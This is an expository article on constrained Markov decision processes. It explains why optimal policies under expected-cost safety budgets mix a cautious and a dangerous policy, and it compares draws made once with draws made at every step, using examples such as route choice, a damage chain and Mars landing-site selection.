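# Randomized optimal policies in constrained decision processes, and whether a safety budget may be met by sometimes running a dangerous policy

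## How a safety budget leads to a mixture of two policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of making decisions in sequence when outcomes are uncertain. At each step an agent (a robot, a program, a ground crew) observes the current state, takes an action and collects a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, such as damage or collisions, and sets a budget for each. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping the costs within their budgets. Engineers have applied the model to robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment, and more recently to fine-tuning language models, where the reward stands for helpfulness and the cost for harm.

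Choosing at random never helps the agent in an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, but it often helps in a CMDP. The best policy then randomly picks, for each run, either a cautious policy or a dangerous one, meaning one that would break the budget if the agent ran it every time. This mixture meets the budget on average because the cautious runs stay far enough under it to offset the dangerous ones. When the budget is a limit on harm, whether an operator should accept this depends largely on what exactly the budget restricts.

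### States, policies and three kinds of budget

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) splits a CMDP into an ordinary MDP and a constraint. The MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a number of steps $H$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, and a distribution over starting states. The constraint usually consists of a safety cost $c(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ for that cost, and a threshold $\xi$.

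A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state. A stationary randomized policy fixes a probability for each action in each state, and the agent draws a new action at every step. The agent can also draw one of several deterministic policies at random before the run and follow it to the end. This is called a mixed policy, and the policies it draws from are its component policies.

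An expected-cost constraint limits the average total cost over all runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \xi .$$

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run ever enters a set $U$ of unsafe states (or, in another version, that its total cost passes a threshold) to a risk bound $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t\in U \text{ for some } t\le H\big]\le \delta .$$

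An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the threshold with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\Big]=1 .$$

Suppose a policy does no damage in 99 runs out of 100 and does 100 units of damage in the remaining one. Its average damage is 1 unit, so it satisfies an expected-cost budget of 1. It also satisfies a chance constraint that allows a 1% probability of damage above 1 unit. It violates an almost-sure constraint with the same threshold, and would do so for any nonzero probability of the bad run.

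Wachi and colleagues count seven formulations in common use, several of which restrict each step separately instead of the total. They remark that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward, and leave the choice to the application. The expected-cost formulation is popular largely because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so one can add a weighted cost to the reward and treat the sum as a single reward. Most algorithms in the widely used open-source libraries build on either the expected-cost or the almost-sure formulation. A developer who picks up such a library has therefore often decided, without noticing, whether a lottery between policies is allowed.

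### Two routes and a coin

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives a very small example. A driver wants to reach a goal with the lowest expected travel cost while keeping the chance of failure to at most 1%. Route A has an expected travel cost of 20 and fails 0.5% of the time. Route B has an expected travel cost of 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. In CMDP terms, travel cost is a negative reward, and the budget applies to a separate safety cost, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe arrival. The expected safety cost is then the probability of failure, so the 1% limit becomes a budget of 0.01.

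A driver who must settle on one route has to take A, at a travel cost of 20, because B breaks the limit. If the driver instead tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the expected travel cost falls to 15 and the failure probability is exactly 1%, which satisfies the constraint.

If a biased coin picks B with probability $p$, the failure probability is $0.5+p$ percent and the travel cost is $20-10p$. The driver wants the largest $p$ the limit allows, which here is one half. A limit of 0.6% would allow $p=0.1$ and a travel cost of 19, and a limit of 1.4% would allow $p=0.9$ and a travel cost of 11.

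On a graph with failure probability on the horizontal axis and travel cost on the vertical axis, route A is the point (0.5, 20) and route B is the point (1.5, 10). A deterministic choice can reach only these two points, but choosing the route with a coin toss can reach any point on the straight segment between them, depending on the coin's bias. The safety limit is a vertical line at 1, which crosses the segment at (1, 15). More generally, mixing replaces the set of available points with its convex hull, the smallest set that contains those points and the segment between any two of its own points.

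An expected-cost budget restricts the product of how dangerous a policy is and how often the agent runs it, so it does not limit how dangerous the policy itself may be. If B were replaced with a route that costs 2 and fails 10.5% of the time, more than ten times the limit, the driver could still take it in one run out of twenty, for an average cost of 19.1 and a failure probability of exactly 1%.

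The gain from randomizing can be large. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example of a CMDP with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 in reward and 1 on a second score, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns nothing on either score, or move right, which earns 1 in reward and loses 1 on the second score. If three-quarters of runs start on the left, always moving gives an average second score of −0.5, which violates the constraint. The best permitted deterministic policy is therefore never to move, which gives an average reward of 0.25. Moving with probability one third brings the average second score to zero and doubles the average reward to 0.5.

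If only 60% of runs start on the left, the best probability of moving rises to two thirds. No single policy is best from every starting point, as one would be in an ordinary MDP, because the constraint applies to the average over all runs. Runs that start on the right stay below the safety limit, which allows those that start on the left to exceed it.

### At the right price, the agent is indifferent

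The Lagrangian method is a natural way to try to remove the constraint. It adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of safety cost to the travel cost, and the agent minimizes the total with no limit on safety cost. The penalty rate $\lambda$ is called the Lagrange multiplier. With $\lambda$ in units of travel cost per percentage point of failure, the totals are $20+0.5\lambda$ for route A and $10+1.5\lambda$ for route B.

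| | Travel cost | Failure | Total at price 5 | Total at price 10 | Total at price 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 20 | 0.5% | 22.5 | 25 | 27.5 |
| Route B | 10 | 1.5% | 17.5 | 25 | 32.5 |
| Fair coin | 15 | 1.0% | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The driver takes B when the price is below 10 and A when it is above 10. At 10, both routes score 25, and so does any coin flip between them, fair or biased, so no price makes the fair coin the unique best choice. The price is also 10 for every limit strictly between 0.5% and 1.5%, so it doesn't determine how often to take B. To find that, the driver has to go back to the limit and solve $0.5+p=1$.

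The same thing happens in any finite CMDP whose optimum must randomize. Fixing the Lagrange multiplier turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimum. As Szepesvári points out, a solver given the correct multiplier may therefore return a deterministic policy that is wrong for the original problem. In the example, it might return A, which leaves half the budget unused, or B, which exceeds the budget. The true optimum ties with infinitely many other policies in this MDP.

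He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy breaks even on average. The uniform strategy is still the one to play, because it is the only one the opponent couldn't exploit by changing strategy. Likewise, if the driver always took B, failures would exceed the limit and whoever set the penalty for failures would raise it, while if the driver always took A, they would lower it. The penalty stays the same only if the driver chooses between A and B by flipping a fair coin.

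*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards induces the desired optimal policy. This counts against the common practice of building a safety limit into the reward as a penalty and tuning the penalty until the behaviour looks right. In the two-route problem, tuning the penalty switches the driver abruptly from B to A, and no setting makes the driver reliably use exactly the permitted risk.

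The price does measure how much the driver can save by tossing a coin. Subtracting the price of the permitted 1% of failure from the driver's lowest total at price $\lambda$ gives the Lagrangian dual function, $\min(20+0.5\lambda,\;10+1.5\lambda)-\lambda$. Its maximum is 15, at $\lambda=10$. The best deterministic choice costs 20, so the duality gap is 5. Ono and colleagues prove that the gap always equals the saving from mixing, under the mild condition that some mixture satisfies the limit with room to spare. Optimization textbooks treat a duality gap as a defect of the method, but in a CMDP it is an amount that an agent can save by randomizing.

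The dual can also be used to find the mixture. With one constraint, Ono and colleagues search for the Lagrange multiplier at which the best policy switches from under the limit to over it, using bisection or a faster root-finding method. The search approaches this value from both sides, so it also produces the cautious and the dangerous policy. Solving two linear equations then gives their weights.

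One example is a path-planning problem on a 100 by 100 grid with obstacles and a 2% limit on collision risk. The cautious policy has an expected path length of 130.8 and hits an obstacle 0.64% of the time. The dangerous policy has an expected length of 98.7 and hits an obstacle 2.28% of the time. The optimal mixture picks the dangerous policy with probability 83%, which gives an expected length of 104.2 and a collision risk of exactly 2%. So the optimal mixture can meet the limit while usually running the policy that breaks it.

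They report that the deterministic solution was the cautious policy, at 130.8, which makes the saving about a fifth. That probably overstates the gain, because they also looked for the deterministic solution by dual optimization, which finds only policies that are optimal for some penalty on risk. It could have missed a deterministic policy with a risk between 0.64% and 2% that is shorter than 130.8. Their test on 200 problems with randomly placed obstacles is a better guide to typical gains. Mixing gave a better solution in 37 of them, though often only marginally better, and changed nothing in the other 163.

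### When no coin is needed

The simplest case is a slack budget. If the limit were 2%, the driver would take B every time and stay half a percentage point below it. The right penalty for failure would then be zero, and the problem would reduce to an ordinary MDP.

The coin is also unnecessary when a deterministic policy uses exactly the full budget and lies on the lower edge of the convex hull. The driver takes A if the limit is 0.5% and B if it is 1.5%. Using the full budget is not enough by itself. Suppose a route C fails exactly 1% of the time, which is the original limit. If C costs 18, the coin between A and B still beats it by 3. C makes the coin unnecessary only if it costs 15 or less.

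With many policies available, the lower edge of the hull is a chain of short segments, and the budget can fall on a corner or between two. Sun and Pappas (2026) give an example of the second case in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*. They study a scheduling problem unrelated to safety, in which sensors share a radio channel and may transmit in at most half of the time slots. The best deterministic schedule transmits at the same rate over a range of penalties per transmission, then jumps to another rate. The budget of one half falls strictly between two of these rates, so the optimal policy must randomize. A budget chosen as a round number will usually fall between two such rates, unless it is slack.

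If the attainable points already form a convex set, mixing adds nothing, as Ono and colleagues prove. In problems with continuous randomness, this can happen without a coin toss. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that deterministic stationary optima exist in a class of CMDPs with atomless transitions, meaning that no single next state has positive probability. Roughly, randomness in the environment can replace the coin toss. For example, a driver who sees a continuous wind reading could take B whenever the reading is below its median. If the wind doesn't affect the risk, this deterministic rule produces the same failure rate as the coin toss. Anyone who objects to the lottery because of its effects should therefore object to this rule too, even though the agent makes no random choice.

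### How much randomness a budget can require

The two-route problem has one constraint, and its solution mixes two policies. In general, an optimal mixed policy for a problem with $K$ constraints needs at most $K+1$ component policies, however many states the problem has.

In outline, the proof uses occupation measures, which record how often, in expectation, a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Average reward and average cost are both linear in these frequencies. In a finite problem, the attainable frequencies form a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each constraint cuts the polytope with a plane. The best remaining point can lie inside a face of the original polytope, but that face has at most one dimension per binding constraint. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of a $K$-dimensional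 face is a weighted average of at most $K+1$ corners. Sun and Pappas show that if only $r$ of the binding constraints are independent, $r+1$ policies are enough.

A similar bound holds for stationary randomized policies. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, considered long-run averages in finite problems where every deterministic policy settles into a single recurring set of states. He proved that the agent never needs to randomize in more than $K$ states. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that for discounted totals, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one would. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) gives a version for a fixed number of steps, where the decisions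 assign patients to treatments.

For a single safety budget, then, a robot with a million states needs to choose randomly in at most one of them, between two actions. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) adds that the components of the optimal mixture can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. With one budget, the cautious and the dangerous policy can therefore be identical except in a single state. This makes the mixture easier to inspect, since a reviewer could in principle look only at the decision made there. The theorems put no limit on how much harm that decision can cause.

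An operator who dislikes randomization can insist on a deterministic policy, but this sacrifices reward and makes the problem harder to compute. With randomization allowed, a finite CMDP with expected-cost constraints is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Without randomization, even one constraint makes the problem NP-hard, as *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Szepesvári sketches why such problems are hard by encoding the puzzle of whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. The points become states and the links become actions. Two constraints together force the discounted number of returns to the start to equal its value for a complete tour. A deterministic policy satisfies both constraints only if it follows such a tour,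 so finding one requires solving the puzzle.

Ross shows that, for long-run averages with one constraint, a round-robin policy, which takes the competing actions in turn on a fixed schedule, does as well as the best randomized policy. The round-robin policy involves no chance, but it must keep track of its place in the schedule, so its action no longer depends only on the state.

The case of one constraint goes back at least to *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985), which was motivated by computer and communication systems with limits on, for example, how often the system may crash. Beutler and Ross proved that the optimum is either one deterministic policy or a random choice between two, made by tossing a biased coin at every step. They called the 
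random choice a "mixed policy", a term the literature now also uses for a single toss before the run. With suitable weights, both methods give the same average reward and the same average cost, but they can distribute the harm across runs quite differently.

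## Drawing once or at every step: the same average, different harm

An agent running a mixed policy tosses a coin once, at the start, and follows the policy it picks for the whole run. Under a stationary randomized policy, it tosses again at every choice, so good and bad outcomes tend to average out over a long run. Sun and Pappas show that in their sensor-scheduling problem, one toss at the start is enough for an optimal policy. The toss selects a group of states, and the agent steers the system into that group and then follows the group's schedule.

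Suppose one schedule transmits in 40% of time slots, another transmits in 60%, and the budget is 50%. If the agent chooses between them with one fair coin toss at the start, every run stays at 40% or 60% forever, so half of all runs permanently exceed the budget. If the agent instead tosses a suitably biased coin each time the schedules disagree, and the system keeps returning to the same states, almost every long run settles at 50%. Both methods average 50% across runs. But if each run were one patient's treatment and each slot a dose, the single toss would give half of the patients too much, while repeated tosses would give almost no one too much.

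Under a stationary randomized policy, an observer who knows the current state learns nothing more about the next action from the earlier ones. Under a mixed policy, a single toss selects the component for the whole run, so earlier actions can reveal which component is running and help predict the next action. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) gives this dependence on earlier actions as the reason a stationary policy may be unable to reproduce a mixture run by run.

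### The conversion formula

A stationary policy can still reproduce the averages. Let $\alpha_i$ be the probability of drawing component $\pi_i$, and let $d_i(s)$ be the expected number of visits that this component makes to state $s$, with later visits discounted if the problem uses discounting. These visit counts, broken down by action, are the occupation measures from the previous section. The equivalent stationary policy is

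$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_i \alpha_i\, d_i(s)} .$$

At each state, a component's weight is proportional to the probability of drawing it times how often it visits that state. If the components are deterministic, the probability of an action at a state is the share of expected visits to that state that come from components choosing that action there.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one state and two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the run. There is no discounting. If the expected-damage budget is 5, a mixed policy can meet it by going left 100 times in 5% of runs and going right immediately in the others, since its average damage is then 5.

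The agent visits the state 101 times under the long component (100 times to go left, once to leave) and once under the short component. The expected number of visits is therefore $0.05\times101+0.95\times1=6$, and the agent goes left on an average of $0.05\times100=5$ of them. So the equivalent stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step.

Averaging the action probabilities directly, without weighting them by visit counts, generally changes the average damage. Here the agent would go left with probability 5% during the first hundred steps, and the average damage would be about 0.05, a hundredth of the budget. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) notes that a policy's value is typically not linear in its action probabilities. It averages occupation measures to merge the policies its learning algorithm passes through into one.

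The formula works because the expected visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the expected arrivals from all states. These equations are linear, so a weighted average of the components' visit counts also satisfies them. With discounting, the equations have exactly one solution for any given stationary policy, so that solution must be the average. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) applies the same reasoning to continuous states, where any average of discounted occupation measures belongs to some stationary randomized policy.

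Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the visit counts, so the conversion preserves both if they share a discount factor. Otherwise they depend on differently weighted visit counts, and one conversion generally can't match both. The conversion can also fail when there is no discounting. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) constructs such problems, in which a particular nonstationary policy has no stationary equivalent. This doesn't happen with the policy above, because each of its runs ends after at most 101 steps.

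The probability that damage exceeds 5 depends on how visits are distributed across runs, which the average visit counts don't determine. An average of six visits could mean six in every run, or 101 in 5% of runs and one in the rest.

### Three ways to average five units of damage

On the chain, a *counting policy* goes left exactly five times and then right. A *coin policy* goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. The *lottery policy* is the mixed policy that goes left 100 times in 5% of runs.

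| | Average damage | Average reward | Standard deviation of damage | Runs above 5 damage | Runs with 100 damage or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting policy | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Coin policy | 5 | 5 | about 5.5 | about 33% | about 1 in 83 million |
| Lottery policy | 5 | 5 | about 21.8 | 5% | 5% |

The coin policy does exactly $n$ units of damage with probability $(5/6)^n\times 1/6$. The variance is $(5/6)/(1/6)^2=30$, so the standard deviation is about 5.5. Damage exceeds 5 units only if the agent goes left six times in a row, which happens with probability $(5/6)^6\approx 0.33$. The most common outcome is no damage, which occurs in one run out of six. For the lottery policy, the variance is $0.05\times100^2-5^2=475$.

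All three policies are optimal under the expected-cost constraint. Each unit of reward comes with a unit of damage, so no policy within the budget can average more than 5 in reward. A developer whose only criterion is expected cost has no reason to prefer one over the others.

Other criteria separate the two policies, but they don't all favour the same one. Damage exceeds 5 units in a third of the coin policy's runs and only a twentieth of the lottery policy's, so a limit on how often that happens would favour the lottery. The coin policy has the lower standard deviation, and most people who had to live with the results of a 100-unit run would also prefer it.

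The lottery could also be far more extreme. An agent that goes left $M$ times with probability $5/M$, and otherwise stops at once, averages 5 units of damage for any $M$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5M-25}$. For $M=10{,}000$ this is about 224. But the budget limits how likely such runs are. If damage is never negative and averages 5, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction $5/M$ of runs do $M$ units or more. The lottery policy reaches this limit for $M=100$, so no policy within the budget makes a run of 100 units more likely than it does.

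### What the histograms compare

Castellano and colleagues simulated the chain to show how an expected-cost constraint differs from an almost-sure one. With an almost-sure threshold of 5, the optimal policy is the counting policy. For an expected-damage budget of $c$, they used the stationary policy that goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$, which is the coin policy when $c=5$. In their plots of total damage per run for several values of $c$, the counting policy caused exactly 5 units every time, while the damage under the stationary policies varied widely. They conclude that even a policy that is optimal for an expected-cost constraint can perform very poorly on safety once deployed.

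That is correct, but the comparison changes two things at once, because the counting policy, unlike the coin policy, also remembers how much damage it has done. The counting policy is optimal for an expected-damage budget of 5 too, so the expected-cost constraint allows the wide histogram but doesn't require it. The coin policy comes up because researchers usually search only among stationary policies. As Castellano and colleagues note, this restriction doesn't worsen the best achievable result when the objective and constraints are expected totals, so a solver that returns the coin policy has solved the stated problem correctly.

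In a second experiment, going left did damage with probability 0.6 instead of always. The agent with memory now goes left until it has done five units of damage. The stationary policy goes left with probability $c/(0.6+c)$, or about 89% for $c=5$. With that budget, both go left $5/0.6\approx8.3$ times on average, so they earn the same average reward.

This time the histograms show the reward per run. The agent with memory always earned at least 5, and Castellano and colleagues describe its returns as tightly concentrated around 10. A direct calculation gives its returns a mean of 8.3 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The stationary policy's returns have a standard deviation of about 8.8, and the agent earns nothing in about 11% of runs. Castellano and colleagues also say that the stationary policies' returns hardly depend on $c$, apart from somewhat longer tails. This can only be true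 of the histogram's general shape, because the average return, $c/0.6$, grows in proportion to the budget.

The paper omits the damage histograms for this experiment because the results were similar to those of the first. For the stationary policy, total damage must have exactly the same distribution as in the first experiment, where every left was harmful, so the histograms can differ only by sampling noise. With $c=5$, damage is still five times as likely as leaving at each step, and the harmless lefts only make the run longer.

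### Splitting a stationary policy into a lottery

The conversion also works in the other direction. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) studies when the occupation measure of a stationary randomized policy is a weighted average of those of simpler policies, each of which fixes an action where the original randomizes. Denardo and colleagues give a formula for the weights when the policy is split at a single state. The probability of drawing the component that always takes action $a$ there is the expected number of times the original policy takes $a$ in that state, divided by the expected number of times the component visits it.

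With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the coin policy makes 4 discounted visits to the state of the chain and goes left in 3.33 of them. An agent that always goes left makes 10 discounted visits. The equivalent lottery therefore gives the always-left policy a weight of $3.33/10$, or one third, and goes right at once in the other two thirds of runs. This weight is lower than the coin policy's five-in-six chance of going left at each visit because the always-left policy, once drawn, goes left at every step.

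Both policies have an average discounted damage of 3.33, but drawing once instead of at every step raises the standard deviation from about 2.6 to about 4.7. The standard deviation understates the change, because drawing once makes the agent do damage forever in a third of the runs. Discounting caps the total for any run at 10 units, so an operator who looks only at discounted damage would record each of these endless runs as 10 units of damage.

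Without discounting, this split is impossible because any positive weight on the always-left component makes the expected damage infinite. The 2012 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for splitting at a single state, and sharper results for finite problems that are discounted or in which every run eventually ends. For these problems, it also gives an efficient algorithm for computing the previous section's ordered list of component policies, each differing from the next at only one state.

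Some policies on the list may have zero weight. In an example from Denardo and colleagues, the agent stays forever in whichever of two states it starts in, and chooses between two actions with equal probability. The list has three policies, but the middle one has zero weight. The other two differ in both states, so a reviewer comparing them has to look at both decisions.

The paper also recommends solving constrained problems by computing an optimal stationary policy and then splitting it. Splitting leaves the expected reward and cost unchanged, so an operator could not tell from the usual output that this step can concentrate the harm in fewer runs.

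### Whether randomness is to blame

In the chain, the counting policy uses no randomization, has no spread, and gives up no reward. But removing randomization is not always enough, and when the coin is tossed matters less than it seems.

An agent with unlimited memory can replace either kind of randomness with the other without changing the whole distribution of damage. It could imitate the coin policy by drawing a number $n$ before the run, with the right probabilities, and then going left $n$ times. It could imitate the lottery policy by tossing a coin only at the first step, going left with probability 5%, and then counting to 100. This is an instance of Kuhn's theorem, by which randomizing over complete plans is equivalent to randomizing at each step with full memory of the past. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) describes the theorem for MDPs. *Computing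 Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses the equivalence to restrict its search to mixed policies without losing anything.

For a fixed number of steps, it is easy to translate a policy that randomizes at every step into a single random draw of a deterministic policy. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) describes a table with one entry for each state and step. Before the run, the agent fills in every entry with an action drawn from the policy's probabilities, and then it looks up its actions as it goes. Each filled-in table is a deterministic policy whose actions may depend on the step, and there are finitely many tables. The translation is much less practical in a process that never ends. Main and Randour note that imitating a coin toss at every step then takes uncountably many component policies,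 infinitely many of which need infinite memory.

Drawing once does not by itself make the harm in the chain more spread out. A fair draw between four lefts and six lefts is also a mixed policy, but its harm has a standard deviation of 1, far below the coin policy's 5.5. The conversion formula turns this draw into that same coin policy, so replacing the single draw with a coin at every step increases the spread here, though it reduces the spread for the lottery policy.

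The version of the chain with a damage probability of 0.6 shows why removing the coin may not help. An agent that always goes left exactly eight times makes no random choices. Its average damage of 4.8 is within the budget, but it still does more than 5 units in about 32% of runs, almost as often as the coin policy. Counting steps keeps every run within the budget only when each step does the same damage. Here, the agent has to track the damage itself and stop when it reaches 5.

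A deterministic rule can reproduce the coin policy's spread exactly if the agent watches the wind, as the driver did in the previous section. Before each step on the chain, the agent takes a fresh reading and goes left if it is below a threshold, set so that this happens with probability five-sixths. A third of its runs still exceed 5 units of damage. Feinberg and Piunovskiy, in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that when the starting state and the transitions are both atomless, for any given policy, optimal or not, some deterministic stationary policy has the same expected totals. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) extend this result in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*.

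### Why memory is free on the chain

Memory removes the spread without lowering reward partly because reward and damage rise together on the chain. A run with 100 units of damage earns 100 in reward, and twenty runs with 5 units each earn the same in total, so the agent gains nothing by concentrating its damage. In many problems concentrating damage does increase reward, for instance when a dangerous shortcut gives a reward only if the agent follows it to the end. Stopping every run at the same level of damage would then lower reward.

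The expected-damage budget is also a whole number. If it were 5.5, the agent could go left five times and lose half a unit of reward, or toss a fair coin to choose between five and six lefts and lose nothing on average. Randomizing would then be useful again, though the standard deviation of the damage would be only 0.5.

Main and Randour give an example in which randomization is necessary even when plans can use unlimited memory. A commuter can cycle to work or try to catch a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants more than a 90% chance of arriving within 40 minutes (time units in the paper) and an average journey of less than 27. No deterministic plan meets both targets, even one that uses memory, such as trying the train twice and then cycling. Randomizing between that plan and one that always waits for the train meets both.

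Most importantly, damage on the chain comes in small amounts, so the agent can track the total and stop in time. It can't do this when the only cost is a single catastrophic failure that ends the run. The total cost is then either 0 or 1, so its average determines its whole distribution. Every policy with an average cost of 0.01 fails in 1% of runs, whether the agent randomizes once, at every step or not at all. A budget of zero also fixes the distribution for any cost that can't be negative, because an average of zero means the cost is zero with probability 1. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this in *SB-TRPO* to turn a ban on ever entering an unsafe state into an expected-cost constraint with a budget of zero.

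The driver from the previous section faces the all-or-nothing case, since every method of meeting the 1% limit exactly gives the same chance of failure. Objections to how harm is spread across runs therefore don't apply. But once the coin picks route B, the driver knows that this trip has a 1.5% chance of failure.

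## Requiring every policy in the draw to meet the budget

An operator can check the driver's 1% limit before the draw, against the average over all the components of the mixed policy, or after the draw, against the one component that the agent is about to run. The fair coin passes the first check but fails the second if it selects route B.

Let $\alpha_i$ be the probability of drawing component $\pi_i$, $C(\pi_i)$ its expected cost and $\xi$ the budget. The two checks are

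$$\text{before: } \sum_i \alpha_i\, C(\pi_i)\le \xi, \qquad\qquad \text{after: } C(\pi_i)\le \xi \ \text{ for every } i \text{ with } \alpha_i>0 .$$

A mixed policy that passes the check after the draw also passes the check before it, because an average of costs within the budget is also within the budget. The converse is false, as the fair coin shows. The expected-cost constraint requires only the check before the draw.

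### A landing site drawn by lot

Ono and colleagues apply their method to choosing where to land on Mars, a case where the difference matters. Uncertainty about the atmosphere and the aerodynamics can put a lander tens of kilometres off target. They simulate a future lander that can correct its course three times, during atmospheric entry, powered descent and a final phase of hazard avoidance. At each stage the lander moves its predicted landing point to a new target within reach, and a random error then shifts that point off the target.

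The map covers a 2 km square of a real site, East Margaritifer, at a resolution of one metre, which gives four million possible landing points at each stage. Pictures from an orbiting camera show where the ground is too dangerous. The planner minimizes the expected distance the rover must drive after landing to visit two scientific targets, subject to a 0.1% limit on the probability of failure.

| | Probability of drawing it | Failure | Expected driving distance |
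|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 84.9% | 0.016% | 645.49 |
| Dangerous policy | 15.1% | 0.574% | 641.02 |
| Mixture | | 0.1% | about 644.8 |

The paper gives no unit for the distances, and the mixture's distance can be calculated from the other numbers. The caption of the landing-site figure gives the risk bound as 0.01, or 1%, but the text gives 0.1%. The results fit the text, because under a 1% limit the lander could use the dangerous policy every time without randomizing.

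The best deterministic policy that Ono and colleagues found is the cautious one. Compared with it, the mixture shortens the drive by about 0.67 units, or 0.1 percent, but makes failure about six times as likely. Over 1,000 landings, the mixture would save about 670 units of driving and lose 0.84 more landers. That is about one more lander lost for every 800 units saved, which is not much more than one rover drives to reach its two targets.

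A mission team would be very unlikely to accept this exchange if someone put it in those terms. The planner accepts it because failures below the limit don't count against a policy, as they would if each failure carried a penalty. A deterministic policy with a 0.1% failure rate and the same driving distance would be an equally bad exchange, and the planner would choose it just as readily. So part of what looks wrong with the mixture comes from the limit rather than the randomization.

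The saving may also be smaller than it looks. Ono and colleagues say that no other policy within the limit has a shorter expected drive, but their search may have missed one, as in their grid example.

### A thousand landers, or one hidden coin

Ono and colleagues concede that choosing a landing site at random may sound unrealistic, and they offer two ways to understand it. One is to imagine 1,000 landers, 999 of which must land safely, and to minimize their total cost. The best plan then sends 849 to the first site and 151 to the second.

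The mission decides in advance which landers go where, so this plan involves no coin flip. The 151 landers bound for the second site each have a 0.574% chance of failure, and together they account for 0.87 of the one loss that the mission expects. The plan is acceptable if the limit applies to the fleet as a whole. If the mission had promised a 99.9% chance of success for each lander, the plan would break that promise for all 151 of these landers.

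The plan also does not reliably land 999 of the 1,000 landers, because one loss is only the average. If the landings fail independently, there is about a 37% chance of losing no lander, a 37% chance of losing exactly one, and a 26% chance of losing two or more, which would miss the stated requirement. If all 1,000 landers followed the cautious policy, the chance of losing two or more would be about 1.2%. A mission willing to accept a 5% chance of losing two or more could send only about 35 landers to the second site instead of 151.

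These figures also depend on losses being independent. If the terrain map had an error at the second site, the mission could lose many of its 151 landers there at once, a risk that the average number of losses does not measure.

Ono and colleagues' other interpretation, which they compare to Schrödinger's cat, has a single lander and a coin whose result the observer doesn't know. For that observer, the probability of failure is still 0.1%. They grant that for someone who learns the result before the landing, the choice is no longer mixed and may violate the limit.

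Both numbers are correct. An insurer who sets a premium before the coin toss should use 0.1%, but once the lander is heading for the second site, the rocks and slopes there give it a 0.574% chance of failure. Hiding the result of the toss changes what an observer can predict but doesn't change that risk.

It would also be difficult to keep the result hidden, because the people who track a descent need to know where the lander is heading. Ono and colleagues mention that operators of the Mars Exploration Rovers decided on course corrections before atmospheric entry subject to a minimum probability of a successful landing, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Operators making such decisions presumably know the target. If they applied the 0.1% limit at that point, they would reject the dangerous policy whenever the coin selected it, about one time in seven, and the lander would follow the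 cautious policy every time. The mixture saves driving only if the operators commit in advance not to reconsider.

### The best component does at least as well as the mixture

If the operator checks the budget after the draw, every policy in the draw must meet it. Randomizing then gains nothing, which can be proved in a few lines.

Let $V(\pi_i)$ be the expected reward of component $\pi_i$. The expected reward of the mixed policy is the weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_i V(\pi_i)$, so it can't exceed the largest of the $V(\pi_i)$. Every component meets the budget, so the agent may run the one with the largest expected reward every time and do at least as well as it would by drawing. Drawing does equally well only if every component that the agent might draw has the same expected reward.

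Therefore, whenever a mixture beats every permitted deterministic policy, at least one of its components breaks the budget. An operator can't remove the dangerous components and keep the gain from mixing.

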